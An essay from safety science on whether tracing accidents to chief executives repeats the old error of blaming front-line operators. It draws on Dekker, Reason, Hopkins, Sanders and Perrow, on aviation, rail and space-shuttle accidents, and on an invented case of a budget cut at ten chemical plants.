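# Whether blaming executives for disasters repeats the mistake of blaming operators

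## From blaming operators to explaining organizations

Safety science studies how accidents happen in hazardous work, such as flying aircraft, running chemical plants or giving anaesthetics, and how to prevent them. Much of the field grew out of dissatisfaction with investigators who traced an accident back to the last person who could have acted differently, usually a pilot, a nurse or a train driver, and stopped there. Researchers urged them to also ask who chose the equipment, wrote the procedures and decided how many people would be on shift. Investigators who do so sometimes end up at a chief executive who cut a maintenance budget or approved a schedule that nobody could keep safely.

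Investigators who trace an accident to executives may have explained it, but they may also have repeated the mistake of blaming operators, this time with someone more senior. Safety researchers developed most of their ideas about blame with operators in mind, and it takes some care to see how far those ideas apply to executives.

### Two views of human error

In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant, Kinnebrook, because their observations did not match. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, use the episode to show how little a dismissal can change. Another astronomer, Bessel, found wide differences between observers in general. The method of the day required them to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw against a hairline in the telescope, and people did this differently. Any successor to Kinnebrook would have faced the same task, and progress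 came from better instruments and methods.

Sidney Dekker, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with tools, procedures and one another), calls the thinking behind such dismissals the bad-apple theory. In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, Dekker (2002) describes the theory's adherents as believing that a complex system would be fine if a few unreliable people did not behave erratically in it. They also believe that human error causes most accidents, and that failures are surprises that do not belong to the system. So their remedies are to retrain, discipline or dismiss the bad apples, and to constrain everyone else with tighter procedures and more automation.

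Dekker contrasts this with what he calls the new view, in which human error is a symptom of deeper trouble and therefore where an inquiry should start. One of his examples is a Boeing 747 that crashed during a typhoon while trying to take off from a runway under construction. The closed runway still had the lights and markings of an open one, and pilots had complained for years that somebody would eventually confuse the two. The head of the country's aviation administration nonetheless announced that human error had led to the disaster. He was right that the crew took the wrong runway, but investigators who stopped there would have left the misleading lights in place for the next crew.

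In the preface to his book, Dekker lists "managerial deficiencies" among the labels that investigators attach to human error when they treat it as a conclusion. So an investigator does not reach the new view merely by replacing a pilot's error with a manager's. Dekker also holds that a root cause is simply the place where someone stopped looking, an idea that leads to his argument from complexity. If he is right, an inquiry ends at the chief executive because the investigators chose to stop there, and they should explain why.

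### Sharp end, blunt end

Safety researchers call the people in direct contact with the hazard, such as drivers and surgeons, the sharp end. The blunt end is the people further away who shape that work through money, rules, staffing and design. Cook and Woods (1994) include managers, system architects, designers and technology suppliers in this group, and in medicine also regulators, hospital administrators and insurance companies.

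Dekker illustrates this with the rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, where a commuter train passed a red signal and ran head-on into an intercity train. Driver error was the first explanation, but it lost credibility once people learned that many drivers had passed the same signal at red in the preceding years, and that their union had been complaining that it was hard to see. The trains also lacked automatic braking, which the industry had considered too expensive.

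"Blunt end" and "sharp end" are relative terms, though, like "upstream" and "downstream". A ward manager is at the blunt end for a nurse and at the sharp end for the hospital's finance director. A chief executive is also under pressure, from a board that can dismiss him, investors who expect a return and competitors who will take his customers if he slows down. Investigators can therefore use the distinction to decide which direction to look in, but not where to stop.

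The psychologist James Reason did more than most to turn attention from operators to organizations. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, separated active failures, the errors and violations of front-line staff that do immediate harm, from latent failures, which are earlier decisions that do no harm until local conditions trigger their effects. Hazardous systems have many layers of defence, so an accident needs several failures at once, each necessary and none sufficient. In the later and more famous picture, the layers are slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason compared latent failures to pathogens already present in a body, and he proposed that people higher in an organization have more opportunity to create them. He could draw on two recent British inquiries, into the capsizing of the ferry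 *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge and the underground fire at King's Cross. In both, the investigators concluded that front-line staff had inherited defects from poor design, conflicting goals and bad management decisions.

Reason also cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants. He concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of these causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of the causes, and failure to follow procedures made up 16% of those, which comes to about 8%. Reason therefore seems to have counted only failures to follow procedures as the operators' own, and to have attributed lack of knowledge and miscommunication to others. That is defensible, but someone who classified the causes differently would have got a different share, so the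 figure reflects how people assign causes at least as much as where the causes lie.

Reason's view of executives shifted over the following decade. In 1990 he assumed that latent failures originate primarily in "the errors of high-level decision makers", though he allowed that some fallible decisions are inevitable even in the best-run organizations. By 2000, in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), he was writing of latent conditions instead, and he said the strategic decisions behind them "may be mistaken, but they need not be". *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the new term to the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, who advised Reason to drop the earlier phrase "latent errors" because a decision can create a weakness in a system without being an error. For example, a board that buys a new fleet to replace an unsafe one may create a training gap that nobody foresaw. An honest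 history of a later crash would include that decision even though it was a good one.

### What people knew at the time

To explain an act, investigators need to know how things looked to the person who did it. The principle of local rationality is that what people did made sense to them given their goals, their knowledge and the pressures on them at the time. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited information and time. Woods and Cook stress that an act can be rational in this sense and still be wrong or against the rules.

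The principle can be stretched too far. Dekker writes that what people do has to make sense to them, "otherwise they would not do it". Read that way, the principle is close to true by definition and would apply to an embezzler as well as to an exhausted pilot. It works better as an instruction to investigators to keep looking until they understand why the person acted, which does not settle whether the person's reason was a good one.

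The principle can apply to managers as well as operators. In *The ETTO Principle*, Erik Hollnagel points out that managers work at a distance from operations, with scattered information and little specialised support, and that they too must trade thoroughness for speed. Reason described more specifically how sensible executives come to underspend on safety. Spending on production brings fairly certain results and quick, clear feedback, whereas successful spending on safety results in an absence of accidents, which depend so much on chance that a year without one proves little. Executives may also filter bad news, for instance by blaming a poor safety record on careless operators. Reason called such reactions understandable, but added that they block the discovery of effective remedies and contribute to further bad decisions.

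Two well-studied biases make it hard to recover anyone's view from before the event. The first, hindsight bias, is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. Woods and Cook describe how Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in the 1970s. Participants read about a historical episode and estimated how likely its various possible endings had been. Those who had been told the actual ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when told to ignore it. In related experiments, people overestimated what others could have foreseen and misremembered what they themselves had expected.

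Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Experimenters test for it by giving two groups the same case with different endings. When Caplan, Posner and Cheney did this with anaesthesiologists, the doctors rated identical care as substandard if the patient suffered serious harm and as up to standard if the patient was unharmed.

When an explosion follows an executive's decision to postpone an inspection by three months, hindsight bias makes the warnings in the file look clearer than they were, and outcome bias makes the postponement look worse than the twenty others that led to no accident. Investigators therefore have a reason to ask what the file looked like before the explosion and to find the other twenty postponements. The executive may still be to blame, since some warnings really are clear.

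### Five senses of "responsible"

Much of the disagreement over blaming executives is about what "responsible" means. People use the word in at least five senses, and another of Dekker's cases shows that a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. A VIP jet had been flying with a fault in the system that controls its pitch, which raises and lowers the nose, and the warning light had been on for four months. During one descent the aircraft began to oscillate violently, and seven passengers who were not wearing seat belts died. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who had taken the light for a false alarm and had not switched on the seat-belt sign at the top of the descent, although the jet's procedures recommended it. Slowing to below 260 knots would have avoided the oscillations, but no manual contained that advice.

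Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one was to blame. The pilots, the maintenance staff who left the fault in place, and whoever wrote manuals without the speed limit were all causally responsible. Each contribution was plausibly a but-for cause, in that the passengers would have lived without it, though it could not have killed them alone.

Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position and exists before anything goes wrong. The captain had such a duty to the passengers. The airline's managers had a duty to send out sound aircraft, including on every uneventful day of those four months.

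Culpability means deserving blame for what one did or failed to do. The case for blaming the pilots over the light is weak because, as Dekker remarks, nobody can ignore a procedure that does not exist. The seat-belt sign is a better reason to blame them, although passengers on such jets expect to walk around and hold meetings, and one of them is often the pilot's employer. Whether the managers are culpable depends on who knew about the light and what they did about it.

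Accountability is the requirement to explain one's decisions and to accept consequences or make repairs. The head of the airline could owe the families an explanation, and have to get the rest of the fleet inspected, even without having heard of the light.

Legal liability is whatever a court can impose under the law in force, so a company may have to pay damages even if no individual in it did wrong. In this case, the pilots, who had inherited the fault from others, faced the threat of criminal punishment.

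"The chief executive was responsible" might therefore be true of this accident in three senses and false in the other two. Critics of blaming executives usually mean culpability, while defenders often mean role responsibility or accountability.

### Fixing blame and fixing problems

In *Assessing Responsibility* (1993), the philosopher John Sanders distinguished fixing blame, which means finding out who is guilty of wrongdoing, from fixing a problem, which means changing things so that the accident does not recur. He argued that the two are different jobs even when somebody is guilty, and that people who have found the guilty party tend to feel that they have dealt with prevention too.

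Sanders's example is the vice president of engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the eve of the 1986 launch that destroyed the shuttle, the company's engineers protested that the cold might stiffen the rubber seals. The vice president backed them at first, but agreed to the launch after somebody asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Sanders did not rule out that the man was at fault. But he thought it possible that almost anyone in that position, under the same pressure from NASA and with the same inconclusive data, would have given way, in which case a new vice president would have been no safer. He suggested that a better remedy might be to require approval from an agency not bound by NASA's schedule. In a note, he conceded that removing a culprit sometimes does fix the problem, though he thought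 this rarer than people suppose.

James Reason observed that people find it more satisfying to blame individuals than institutions, and that managers have an interest in separating an unsafe act from the organization around it. Managers have no such interest in an inquiry that blames executives, which is some reason to trust its findings a little more. The reason is weak, because a board can protect its reputation by blaming a chief executive, much as an airline can by blaming a captain.

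Sanders's argument may not transfer from operators to executives in one respect. Dismissing an operator leaves the next one in the same setting. A chief executive helped create that setting, so a successor might change it, or might find that the board, the investors and the market had already shaped most of it. The first question is therefore whether executives' own choices make a difference, beyond the pressures anyone in the post would face.

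If they do, that still leaves the questions of whether blaming executives is fair and whether it makes the next accident less likely. Fairness depends on what a particular executive knew and could have done, on whether a comparable person would probably have acted the same way (the substitution test), and on how well anybody can judge these things once the outcome is known. An executive might fully deserve blame that prevents nothing. Punishment might also make other executives more careful, or more careful only about what they put in writing, whether or not the punished executive deserved it.

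## The argument that blaming executives repeats the error

Dekker thinks that many investigators who look beyond pilots to executives are still looking for the same kind of thing. In *Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0* (2011), he calls their method Systems Thinking 1.0 and defines it as "finding more broken parts further away in time and space from the accident". The parts might be a worn screw, an incomplete checklist, a weak maintenance programme or a lax regulator. Such investigators explain one failure by an earlier one without finding out why competent people had been content with the arrangement before the accident.

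In *Drifting into failure*, a chapter written for managers, Dekker (2013) makes the same complaint about investigators who find the broken part in a layer of management or in a board's oversight. The publisher of *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, a later version of his handbook, warns in its description of the book that finding an error "by any other human" is only a beginning.

In these passages Dekker discusses how to explain accidents. He does not ask whether a chief executive deserves blame, though he later gave evidence at the trial of one. Anyone who uses the passages to defend an executive has to add further argument.

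### How ordinary decisions add up to an accident

Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The aircraft had a small wing at the tail that tilted to keep the nose level. A nut travelling along a greased jackscrew moved this wing. The nut's thread had worn away, so the nut no longer held and the pilots could not control the nose.

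In the mid-1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 the airline switched to greasing it every eight months, or about every 2,550 hours. Committees of airlines, manufacturers and regulators shaped these changes, often by rescheduling whole packages of checks, and each new interval looked only modestly longer than the last.

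Missing one greasing would have left the jackscrew ungreased for about 700 hours under the original schedule, but for over 5,000 hours under the last one. The state of the recovered jackscrew suggested that something like the longer gap had occurred. Decisions that other people had made over thirty years, for other reasons, had made a once harmless omission dangerous.

Dekker's *Drift into Failure* describes how small, everyday decisions can add up to a massive breakdown. He thinks competition for scarce resources pushes organizations toward failure in steps small enough to be hard to notice. Small differences early on can have large effects later. The technology also behaves in ways its designers did not predict. They expected the jackscrew to last 30,000 hours without inspections for wear, but reports of excessive wear came in after about a year. The boards, committees and regulators that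 should control the risk help to make each change look acceptable. As long as nothing goes wrong, people take past results as evidence of safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her study of the *Challenger* launch.

Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The complexity of failure*, use complexity theory to argue that accidents are emergent, meaning that they arise from the relations among the parts of a system and that nobody could find them by examining the parts separately. They cite Scott Snook's study of two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook first suspected the pilots, then the air controllers, then the task force that ran the operation, and each time he ended up sympathizing with them.

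Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA had gradually come to treat strikes by falling foam as a maintenance issue, which it could clear more quickly than a flight-safety issue. This was one decision among tens of thousands. Dekker and his co-authors also argue that it is unfair to single out such everyday decisions for accountability, for instance by prosecuting someone, when they stand out only in hindsight and probably nobody could have foreseen where they would lead.

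### The objection step by step

The whole objection to blaming executives, with Dekker's own steps separated from the additions, runs roughly as follows.

1. An operator's error needs explaining, and dismissing the operator leaves the conditions behind it in place. Dekker wrote this, and it is the core of his new view.
2. Accidents in complex systems emerge from relations among many decisions, most of which seemed normal at the time. Dekker and his co-authors wrote this.
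3. A search for the broken part therefore misleads investigators at every level, including senior management and the board. Dekker wrote this about explaining accidents.
4. Executives, like operators, act on partial information and under competing goals. Dekker says this of managers and decision makers in general, so applying it to chief executives is a short step.
5. Hindsight bias distorts judgements of executives as well as of operators. Dekker and his co-authors say this of decision makers generally.
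6. It is therefore unfair to hold executives to account for decisions that preceded an accident. Dekker and his co-authors wrote this only about everyday decisions, so applying it to everything an executive decides is an extension.
7. Punishment makes people less candid, so executives who fear it will hear and record less bad news. The first part is a common argument for protecting operators, and the part about executives is an extension.
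8. Blaming the chief executive therefore repeats the mistake of blaming the operator. This conclusion is an extension too.

Some of Dekker's readers extend his argument against blame to executives. GovLoop's *How Organizations Fail*, a summary of *Drift into Failure* on a website for public servants, describes a misguided "chase for someone to blame" and cites as examples the experts who blamed executives after Enron, the BP oil spill and the mortgage crisis.

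### Does emergence rule out causes?

Dekker's account of flight 261 implies that particular decisions caused the accident, although the word "emergent" can suggest that none did. This is because if a small change can have a large effect, the effect would not have followed without it. The passengers would probably have lived if somebody had greased the jackscrew on time, and perhaps also if the airline had kept its 1985 maintenance interval. These are but-for causes, and Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, argues that investigators who want to prevent accidents need no stronger kind.

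Emergence is another reason for investigators to resist outcome bias, since a small decision can contribute to a huge disaster. It is also a reason to doubt that dismissing whoever approved the change will prevent the next accident, which may well come from a different combination of decisions.

But-for causes are harder to identify when many people make the same choice. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used a formula called the Gaussian copula to estimate how likely pooled mortgages were to default together, and relied on those estimates to trade securities built from the mortgages. Dekker writes that the formula spread because everybody else was using it, and that firms that held back risked being left behind. A single chief executive who refused to use it probably could not have prevented the crisis, but he might have prevented his own bank's losses. Whether a chief executive's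 decision to use the formula was a but-for cause therefore depends on which harm is in question.

Dekker and colleagues make the more radical claim that no procedure can establish which account of an accident is correct. They add that some accounts are still better than others, and they want investigators to collect several from different perspectives. Those should then include an account of how the chief executive set the maintenance budget. A critic who accepts this view can object to people who present that account as the whole story, but has no obvious ground for calling the account itself a mistake.

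### Does understanding a decision excuse it?

Executives know less about their companies than outsiders tend to imagine. Dekker says that in a complex system, everyone responds to the information close at hand and nobody knows the full effects of their own actions. Like Reason, he notes that managers can see what a decision saves more easily than the harm it does to safety.

All this may explain an executive's decision without excusing it. In Dekker's account of the mortgage market, banks earned a commission when they issued securities and fees afterwards, and they kept no liability for the underlying loans. So it made sense to issue as many securities as possible without looking closely at their quality. The managers' reasons are easy to understand, and those reasons are much of what people hold against them. Excusing the managers would require showing something more, for example that they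 could not have found out how bad the loans were, or that refusing would have required a greater sacrifice than anyone could reasonably ask.

Dekker's advice to managers also assumes that they have choices, since it would be pointless if they could not act on it. He thinks they should feel uneasy when they are convinced that the business is getting faster, better and cheaper, and should bring in outsiders, who may notice what insiders have come to see as normal. He also thinks somebody on the board needs the courage to say no when everybody else says yes. An executive who neglected this advice is not automatically culpable, since the need for it may not have been obvious at the time, but investigators can reasonably ask what the executive did to detect drift and what he could have done.

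Dekker likes a remark by the social scientist Scott Page, that an action in a complex system controls almost nothing but influences almost everything. This partly supports the objection, because a chief executive who cannot control what happens should not answer for every result as though he had chosen it. But an executive whose decisions influence almost everything also has a reason to check their effects.

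### Hindsight and foresight

Dekker and colleagues think the law of negligence expects too much foresight. They quote a definition that requires people to avoid acts they could reasonably foresee were "likely to cause harm", and reply that nobody can have the complete knowledge needed to predict a complex system. But they later accept that decision makers can assess probabilities, though not certainties, and the definition requires only foresight of what is likely. An executive who accepts a one-in-fifty chance of a fatal explosion to save a week has decided badly even if nothing explodes.

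It is hard to work out how likely a disaster looked beforehand. In 1997 mechanics measured the wear in the jackscrew assembly of the aircraft that later crashed and found it exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inches. They measured again, got a better result and released the aircraft without replacing any parts. In 1999 a supervisor in the regulator's Seattle office wrote that, without more inspectors, Alaska Airlines faced a heightened risk of accidents.

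The rules allowed an aircraft at the limit to fly, and Dekker points out that few regulators anywhere would say they had enough staff, so neither warning was as clear then as it looks now. If supervisors write hundreds of similar memos in an ordinary year and an accident almost never follows, we can infer little about the person who filed this one away. We could infer more if the memo had named the jackscrew.

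The argument about fairness also covers fewer cases than the objection requires. It applies to people who made everyday decisions that nobody would have singled out before the accident, but not to an executive who overrode a specific written warning or made an unusual decision over his own engineers' protests. Many decisions reach a chief executive because they are unusual. A decision about how often to lubricate one screw may never reach him. In that case the argument from hindsight is stronger, and the question is whether he should have had some way of hearing about it.

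### Why people want a culprit, and who gets to choose one

Dekker has also asked why people find it so hard to stop looking for a culprit. He and the anthropologist James Nyce trace this partly to a Christian tradition, shaped by Augustine's reading of the story of Adam and Eve, in which suffering results from somebody's free choice to do wrong. They think that finding a culprit also relieves anxiety, since an accident that arose from ordinary work could happen again. They compare prosecutions after accidents with witch trials, such as the one in Rättvik, Sweden, in 1671, where seventy people stood trial and more than 500 children testified about night flights to the devil's home.

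Blaming a chief executive may be even more satisfying than blaming a pilot, because the executive is better known and much better paid. But the blame can still be correct. Unlike the people accused in Rättvik, who could not have caused anyone's misfortune by witchcraft, an executive can make an accident more likely by cutting a budget. The comparison with witch trials gives investigators a reason to check their explanation of the cause carefully, and perhaps to distrust the relief they feel when they find someone to blame.

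Much of Dekker and Nyce's *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (2013) weakens the case for sparing executives. They criticize safety science for rarely dealing with power or access to resources. Safety researchers recommend commitment from senior management, for example, without asking who gets to set the priorities. Dekker and Nyce also quote Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, who saw, as Reason did, that managers benefit when an inquiry blames operators.

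They also cite two crashes of Boeing 737s. The manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pushed the wrong rudder pedal, but the rudder's control units turned out to need a very expensive repair. In another case, a court convicted a nurse of manslaughter over a fatal medication error. A doctor had written an ambiguous order for the drug without signing it, and the order disappeared a few days after the death, so the nurse could never use it in her defence.

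If powerful people can shift blame downwards, investigators have a reason to look harder at executives. Investigators also seem to make the older mistake of blaming operators much more often. Dekker and colleagues cite an analysis of US aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006, 96% of which were officially attributed in large part to the flight crew.

Dekker and Nyce treat power as a process, present in procedures, in what counts as knowledge, and in everyday dealings between people. A nurse takes part in this process when she chooses how urgently to describe a symptom, because her tone may get a doctor to act. Dekker and Nyce do not want readers to conclude that executives hold the power and use it to protect themselves. They suggest that operators get the blame mainly because causal links are easier to demonstrate close to the accident than far from it.

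On this view, it is naive to treat the chief executive as the source of everything a company does. But the view does not imply that everyone has the same power. A nurse who can make a doctor hurry still cannot hire a second nurse for the night shift. And if distant causes are harder to demonstrate, investigators will tend to miss what executives contributed, even when nobody is hiding anything.

Executives can also use the systems view themselves. BP analysed the Deepwater Horizon disaster with a model of successive layers of defence, and some observers took this as an attempt to spread liability among the companies involved. The analysis could still be right, but it is reasonable to ask whether a company applies the same model when a junior employee makes a mistake. Dekker and Nyce report that nurses consider their hospitals' disciplinary arrangements less fair than doctors do, and that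 staff believe the punishment depends on who made the error. A hospital would confirm that belief if it blamed nurses for their errors but attributed executives' errors to the system.

### Whether fear keeps bad news from the top

The argument about candour is strong for operators because they often know things nobody else does. If a nurse expects punishment for reporting that she almost gave the wrong drug, the hospital may never learn that two vials look alike. Some pilots and clinicians have refused to cooperate with inquiries after prosecutors charged their colleagues.

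Executives are in a different position because they hear much of the bad news from other people, but fear of blame could still do damage. An executive who expects to be blamed for what he knew has a reason to avoid receiving warnings, ask for them by telephone, or have a lawyer sit in on safety meetings to keep the discussion confidential. His subordinates will soon learn which reports he doesn't want. Dekker describes a related effect that doesn't require fear: people who are good at expressing the organization's existing priorities get promoted, so senior management fills up with people who share them.

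Whether blame makes an executive worse informed depends on what others blame him for. If they blame him only for what he knew, he gains by not knowing. If they also blame him for failing to find out, ignorance protects him less and he has a reason to ask, though he might still settle for collecting reassuring reports. The objection is therefore right about careless forms of blame, but it does not follow that every way of holding executives to account would make them worse informed.

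### If executives are cleared, who is left?

The same reasoning seems to clear everyone else of blame. A board depends on what managers tell it and faces pressure from investors, which may be funds acting for people who do not know what they own. Regulators have too few inspectors, and Dekker observes that a civil servant may win promotion by designing a programme that needs fewer of them. Each acts on partial information under competing goals, and each can point to someone else who set those conditions.

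The search for explanations can go further. The Boeing 747 whose crew took the closed runway was leaving Taipei, where a critical taxiway light had burnt out. Dekker and colleagues trace the burnt-out light to international design rules, which did not bind Taiwan because it was outside the United Nations, and then to the Chinese civil war. This may be good history, but an airport manager could have done a great deal about the light and nothing about the war.

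Reason complained that explanations that reach this far dilute accountability. Dekker and Nyce acknowledge a related problem. They suggest that by leaving the question of responsibility open, researchers may have helped bring about the prosecutions they dislike, because people who find no moral judgement in an accident report look for one in court.

Dekker partly answers this by saying that investigators cannot use systems theory to decide where to draw the boundary of a system, and that the choice depends on the question they want to examine. A historian of the Taipei crash can go back to the civil war. Someone trying to prevent another crash can stop at whoever can change the lights or the rules about them. Someone assigning accountability can ask whose job it was to keep the runway safe, and would have to include the airport's managers whether or not they deserved blame for the dead bulb.

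Several people might therefore owe explanations and repairs after an accident for which nobody is culpable. A follower of Dekker could accept that, and it would keep the regress from ending with nobody answerable. The claim that nobody is ever culpable is less plausible. If partial information and competing pressures always excused people fully, they would excuse the banker who avoided looking at his loans as much as the pilot who misread a sign in a typhoon. How far they excuse someone depends on how much time, information and choice that person had, and a chief executive preparing next year's budget usually has more of all three than a pilot on a dark runway.

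## The argument that executives bear a distinct responsibility

A chief executive and a pilot both act on partial information, but the chief executive can usually do more about it. People who defend holding executives responsible rely on such differences. They can agree with Dekker that an operator's error needs explaining and still deny that what excuses the operator also excuses the executive who set the budget.

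### How the positions differ

An executive decides how much money goes to maintenance, what managers must do to earn a bonus, and how much risk the company will accept to meet a deadline. Operators mostly have to work within these decisions. This difference matters to causation because one decision about money or bonuses can change the work of thousands of people in the same direction. For example, an executive who halves the number of technicians makes skipped tests more likely at every site, while one tired technician may skip a test at a single site.

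Executives also cannot leave the decision about risk to engineers. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that if NASA simply put safety first, it would never launch anything. Engineers can estimate how dangerous a launch is, but whether the danger is worth accepting is partly a moral and political question that somebody with authority has to answer. An executive who approves a budget and a schedule has answered it, even if nobody at the meeting mentioned safety.

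Role responsibility depends largely on the authority to stop work and on the terms of the job. Operators often have a right to stop an unsafe job, but they may have to justify doing so to a supervisor with a target to meet. Chief executives can shut a plant for a month and defend the decision to the board. They also accepted a job that makes them answerable for the whole company, and people often justify their pay on those grounds.

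Time, information and personal gain mainly affect how culpable an executive is. A pilot may have seconds to decide, whereas an executive setting a budget has months and can ask for a second opinion. An executive who lacks a figure can order someone to produce it, but a technician who asks headquarters for its risk estimates will probably not get them. An executive may also earn a bonus from a saving that endangers only other people, while a pilot who takes a shortcut is also in danger. The bonus does not prove a bad motive, but it weakens the excuse that all the pressure came from outside.

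These are differences of degree. An executive in a sudden crisis may have only an hour to decide, and a ship's captain has great authority at sea. Investigators should therefore check which of these advantages a particular person had rather than infer them from a job title.

### Causes that somebody can control

Dekker distrusts explanations that trace an accident back to particular earlier decisions, partly because he thinks they depend on a mechanical view of the world inherited from Descartes and Newton. In his account, Newton's third law leads people to assume that every effect has an equal cause, so a disaster must have an equally large failure behind it. Hopkins replies that this misreads the law. When someone fires a fatal shot, the trigger pushes back on the finger as hard as the finger pushes on the trigger, but the size of those forces has nothing to do with the death that follows.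 Newtonian physics, like Dekker's own view, therefore allows a mundane maintenance decision to cause a catastrophe.

Dekker also doubts the value of looking back, because nobody knows enough about the past to say that it had to lead to a given future. Hopkins replies that this matters only if investigators are looking for sufficient causes, which make an outcome inevitable, and that they need only but-for causes, without which the accident would not have happened. Every accident has infinitely many of these, including some that nobody can do much about, such as an injured worker having come to work that day. Hopkins therefore recommends concentrating on the but-for causes that someone can control.

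This practical rule for choosing causes often leads to managers. Hopkins notes that no unsafe act by the crews contributed to the loss of the *Challenger* or the *Columbia*, and that both accidents resulted from management decisions before launch. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason's study of accident reports similarly led him, in the early 1990s, to add a separate path to his diagram, one that ran from managers' decisions to weakened defences without passing through an operator's error.

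Reason also worried in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote in time and place from the accident. Mark Young and colleagues warned in 2004 that investigators who applied his model rigidly could end up on a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main factor was an ordinary human error. Reason expressed a similar worry when he complained about diluted accountability.

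Causal responsibility does not shrink in this way. If an accident needed three failures, each was necessary, and discovering a fourth does not change that. But as more contributors are found, each gets less attention and perhaps less pressure to put things right. Hopkins's rule helps by excluding contributors who could not have done anything, though it can still leave a long list. Being able to control a cause is also not the same as being to blame for it.

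Hopkins concedes that hindsight can bias judgement when the purpose is to allocate blame, most of all in negligence trials, where a court may decide too easily that a reasonable person would have acted differently. When the purpose is prevention, he considers hindsight a virtue because it reveals things the participants could not see. He is mostly right, although investigators with hindsight may still focus too much on the one defence that happened to fail. His argument therefore supports investigating executives' decisions, but it gives no reason to think that people will judge the executives fairly.

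### A budget cut at ten plants

An invented case shows how someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. A company runs ten similar chemical plants, each with a $2 million annual maintenance budget. The chief executive orders every plant to cut that budget by 10% and lets the plant managers decide where. The plants have relief valves, which release gas when the pressure gets too high. A few months later, an untested valve sticks shut at one plant, causing an explosion that kills five people.

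The company's engineers had estimated the yearly chance of a fatal explosion at 1 in 1,000 for each plant before the cut and 1 in 200 after it. For the ten plants together, the yearly chance rose from about 1% to about 5%. The cut saved $2 million a year, but since an explosion would cost the company $150 million, it added about $6 million a year in expected losses, not counting the deaths.

On these figures, four out of every five explosions after the cut would not have happened without it, so the cut was probably a but-for cause of this one. Investigators could become more confident by checking whether the old budget would have paid for a test of that valve, and whether the test would have found the fault.

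The technician had 30 valves to test, and each test took two hours. He had been given 60 hours for this in the past but now had 20. He tested 10 valves, looked over the other 20 and signed for all 30.

The plant manager had committed $1.7 million of her budget to wages and contracts that she could not change that year. That left $180,000 for valve tests and $120,000 for painting and roof repairs. If she had cancelled all the painting and repairs, she would still have had to take $80,000 from the valve tests. She took $120,000 from the tests and $80,000 from painting and repairs, which left a third of the testing money and so a third of the testing hours. If she had taken only the unavoidable $80,000 from the tests, the technician would have had about 33 hours, enough for 16 valves.

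The substitution test compares each of these people with somebody in the same position, with the same information and pressures. Anyone in the technician's place would have left about twenty valves untested, because nobody can do 60 hours of work in 20. He also signed for the valves he had not tested. If most technicians at the other plants did the same, dismissing him would change little. But the false records hid the shortage from people who might have acted on it, so he may deserve some criticism even if the practice was common.

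Investigators can compare the plant manager with the nine others who received the same order. If seven of them cut only $80,000 from their valve tests, the other $40,000 she cut was her own decision, and an unusual one. If most of them did what she did, investigators should look at what all ten had in common, such as a headquarters that complained about shabby buildings and never asked about valves. They should also find out whether she warned headquarters, since she had a duty to pass on what she knew even if she could not refuse the cut.

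The chief executive has no such peer group. Other chief executives run different plants for different boards, and few of them will say frankly what they would have done. Investigators have to imagine what a comparable executive would have done, and they do so already knowing about the explosion. This makes the test least reliable for the chief executive, who has the most power over the budget.

### If any chief executive would have done it

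Suppose investigators could establish that almost any chief executive would have ordered the cut. Sanders reasoned this way about the vice president at Morton Thiokol to suggest that a replacement would have been no safer. But one might equally conclude that chief executives as a class are too willing to risk other people's lives.

If other chief executives would have made the same cut, whether that excuses this one depends on their reasons. They have an excuse if none of them could have known that the cut would affect the valves, or if the only alternative was bankruptcy and ten abandoned plants. But suppose the chief executive had read the engineers' estimate and would get a $400,000 bonus for meeting his cost target. The chance that no plant would explode was about 95% in any one year and about 78% over five years in the job. A selfish executive could therefore expect to collect the bonus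 and leave before anything happened, although the cut was a bad bargain even for his own company. If most chief executives would make the same choice for the same reason, that explains the decision but doesn't excuse it.

The test is hard to apply partly because "same position" and "same pressures" are unclear. The executive may have negotiated his own bonus, whereas the technician did not choose his 20 hours. If the imaginary substitute has the same bonus, the same ambition and the same indifference to the valves, he will make the same decision, and nobody could be blamed under the test. Whoever applies it has to decide which pressures come with the job and which come from the person. I'd count a lender's demand for repayment as part of the job, and an executive's wish for a larger bonus mostly as his own.

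Even a damning result might be a poor reason to dismiss the executive. If the bonus would have led any successor to make the same cut, the board should change the bonus. The executive might still deserve blame, because the test is better for predicting whether a replacement would help than for deciding what someone deserves.

### Executives who knew

Some executives know what they are risking. In *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow uses the term "executive failure" for cases in which top executives make "deliberate, knowing choices" that harm the organization, its customers or its surroundings. He distinguishes this from ordinary organizational failure, in which people lack information or resources, or do their jobs badly. His main example is the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, which he says came close to a serious accident because of its executives' conduct.

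In Perrow's account, Millstone's executives ignored warnings from their own experienced staff, though they did not want a near-meltdown. This is close to what critics call the amoral calculator, a manager who knowingly sacrifices safety to save money or meet a schedule. The chief executive in the invented case fits that description if he read the estimate of 1 in 200 and ordered the cut anyway, but not if the estimate never reached him.

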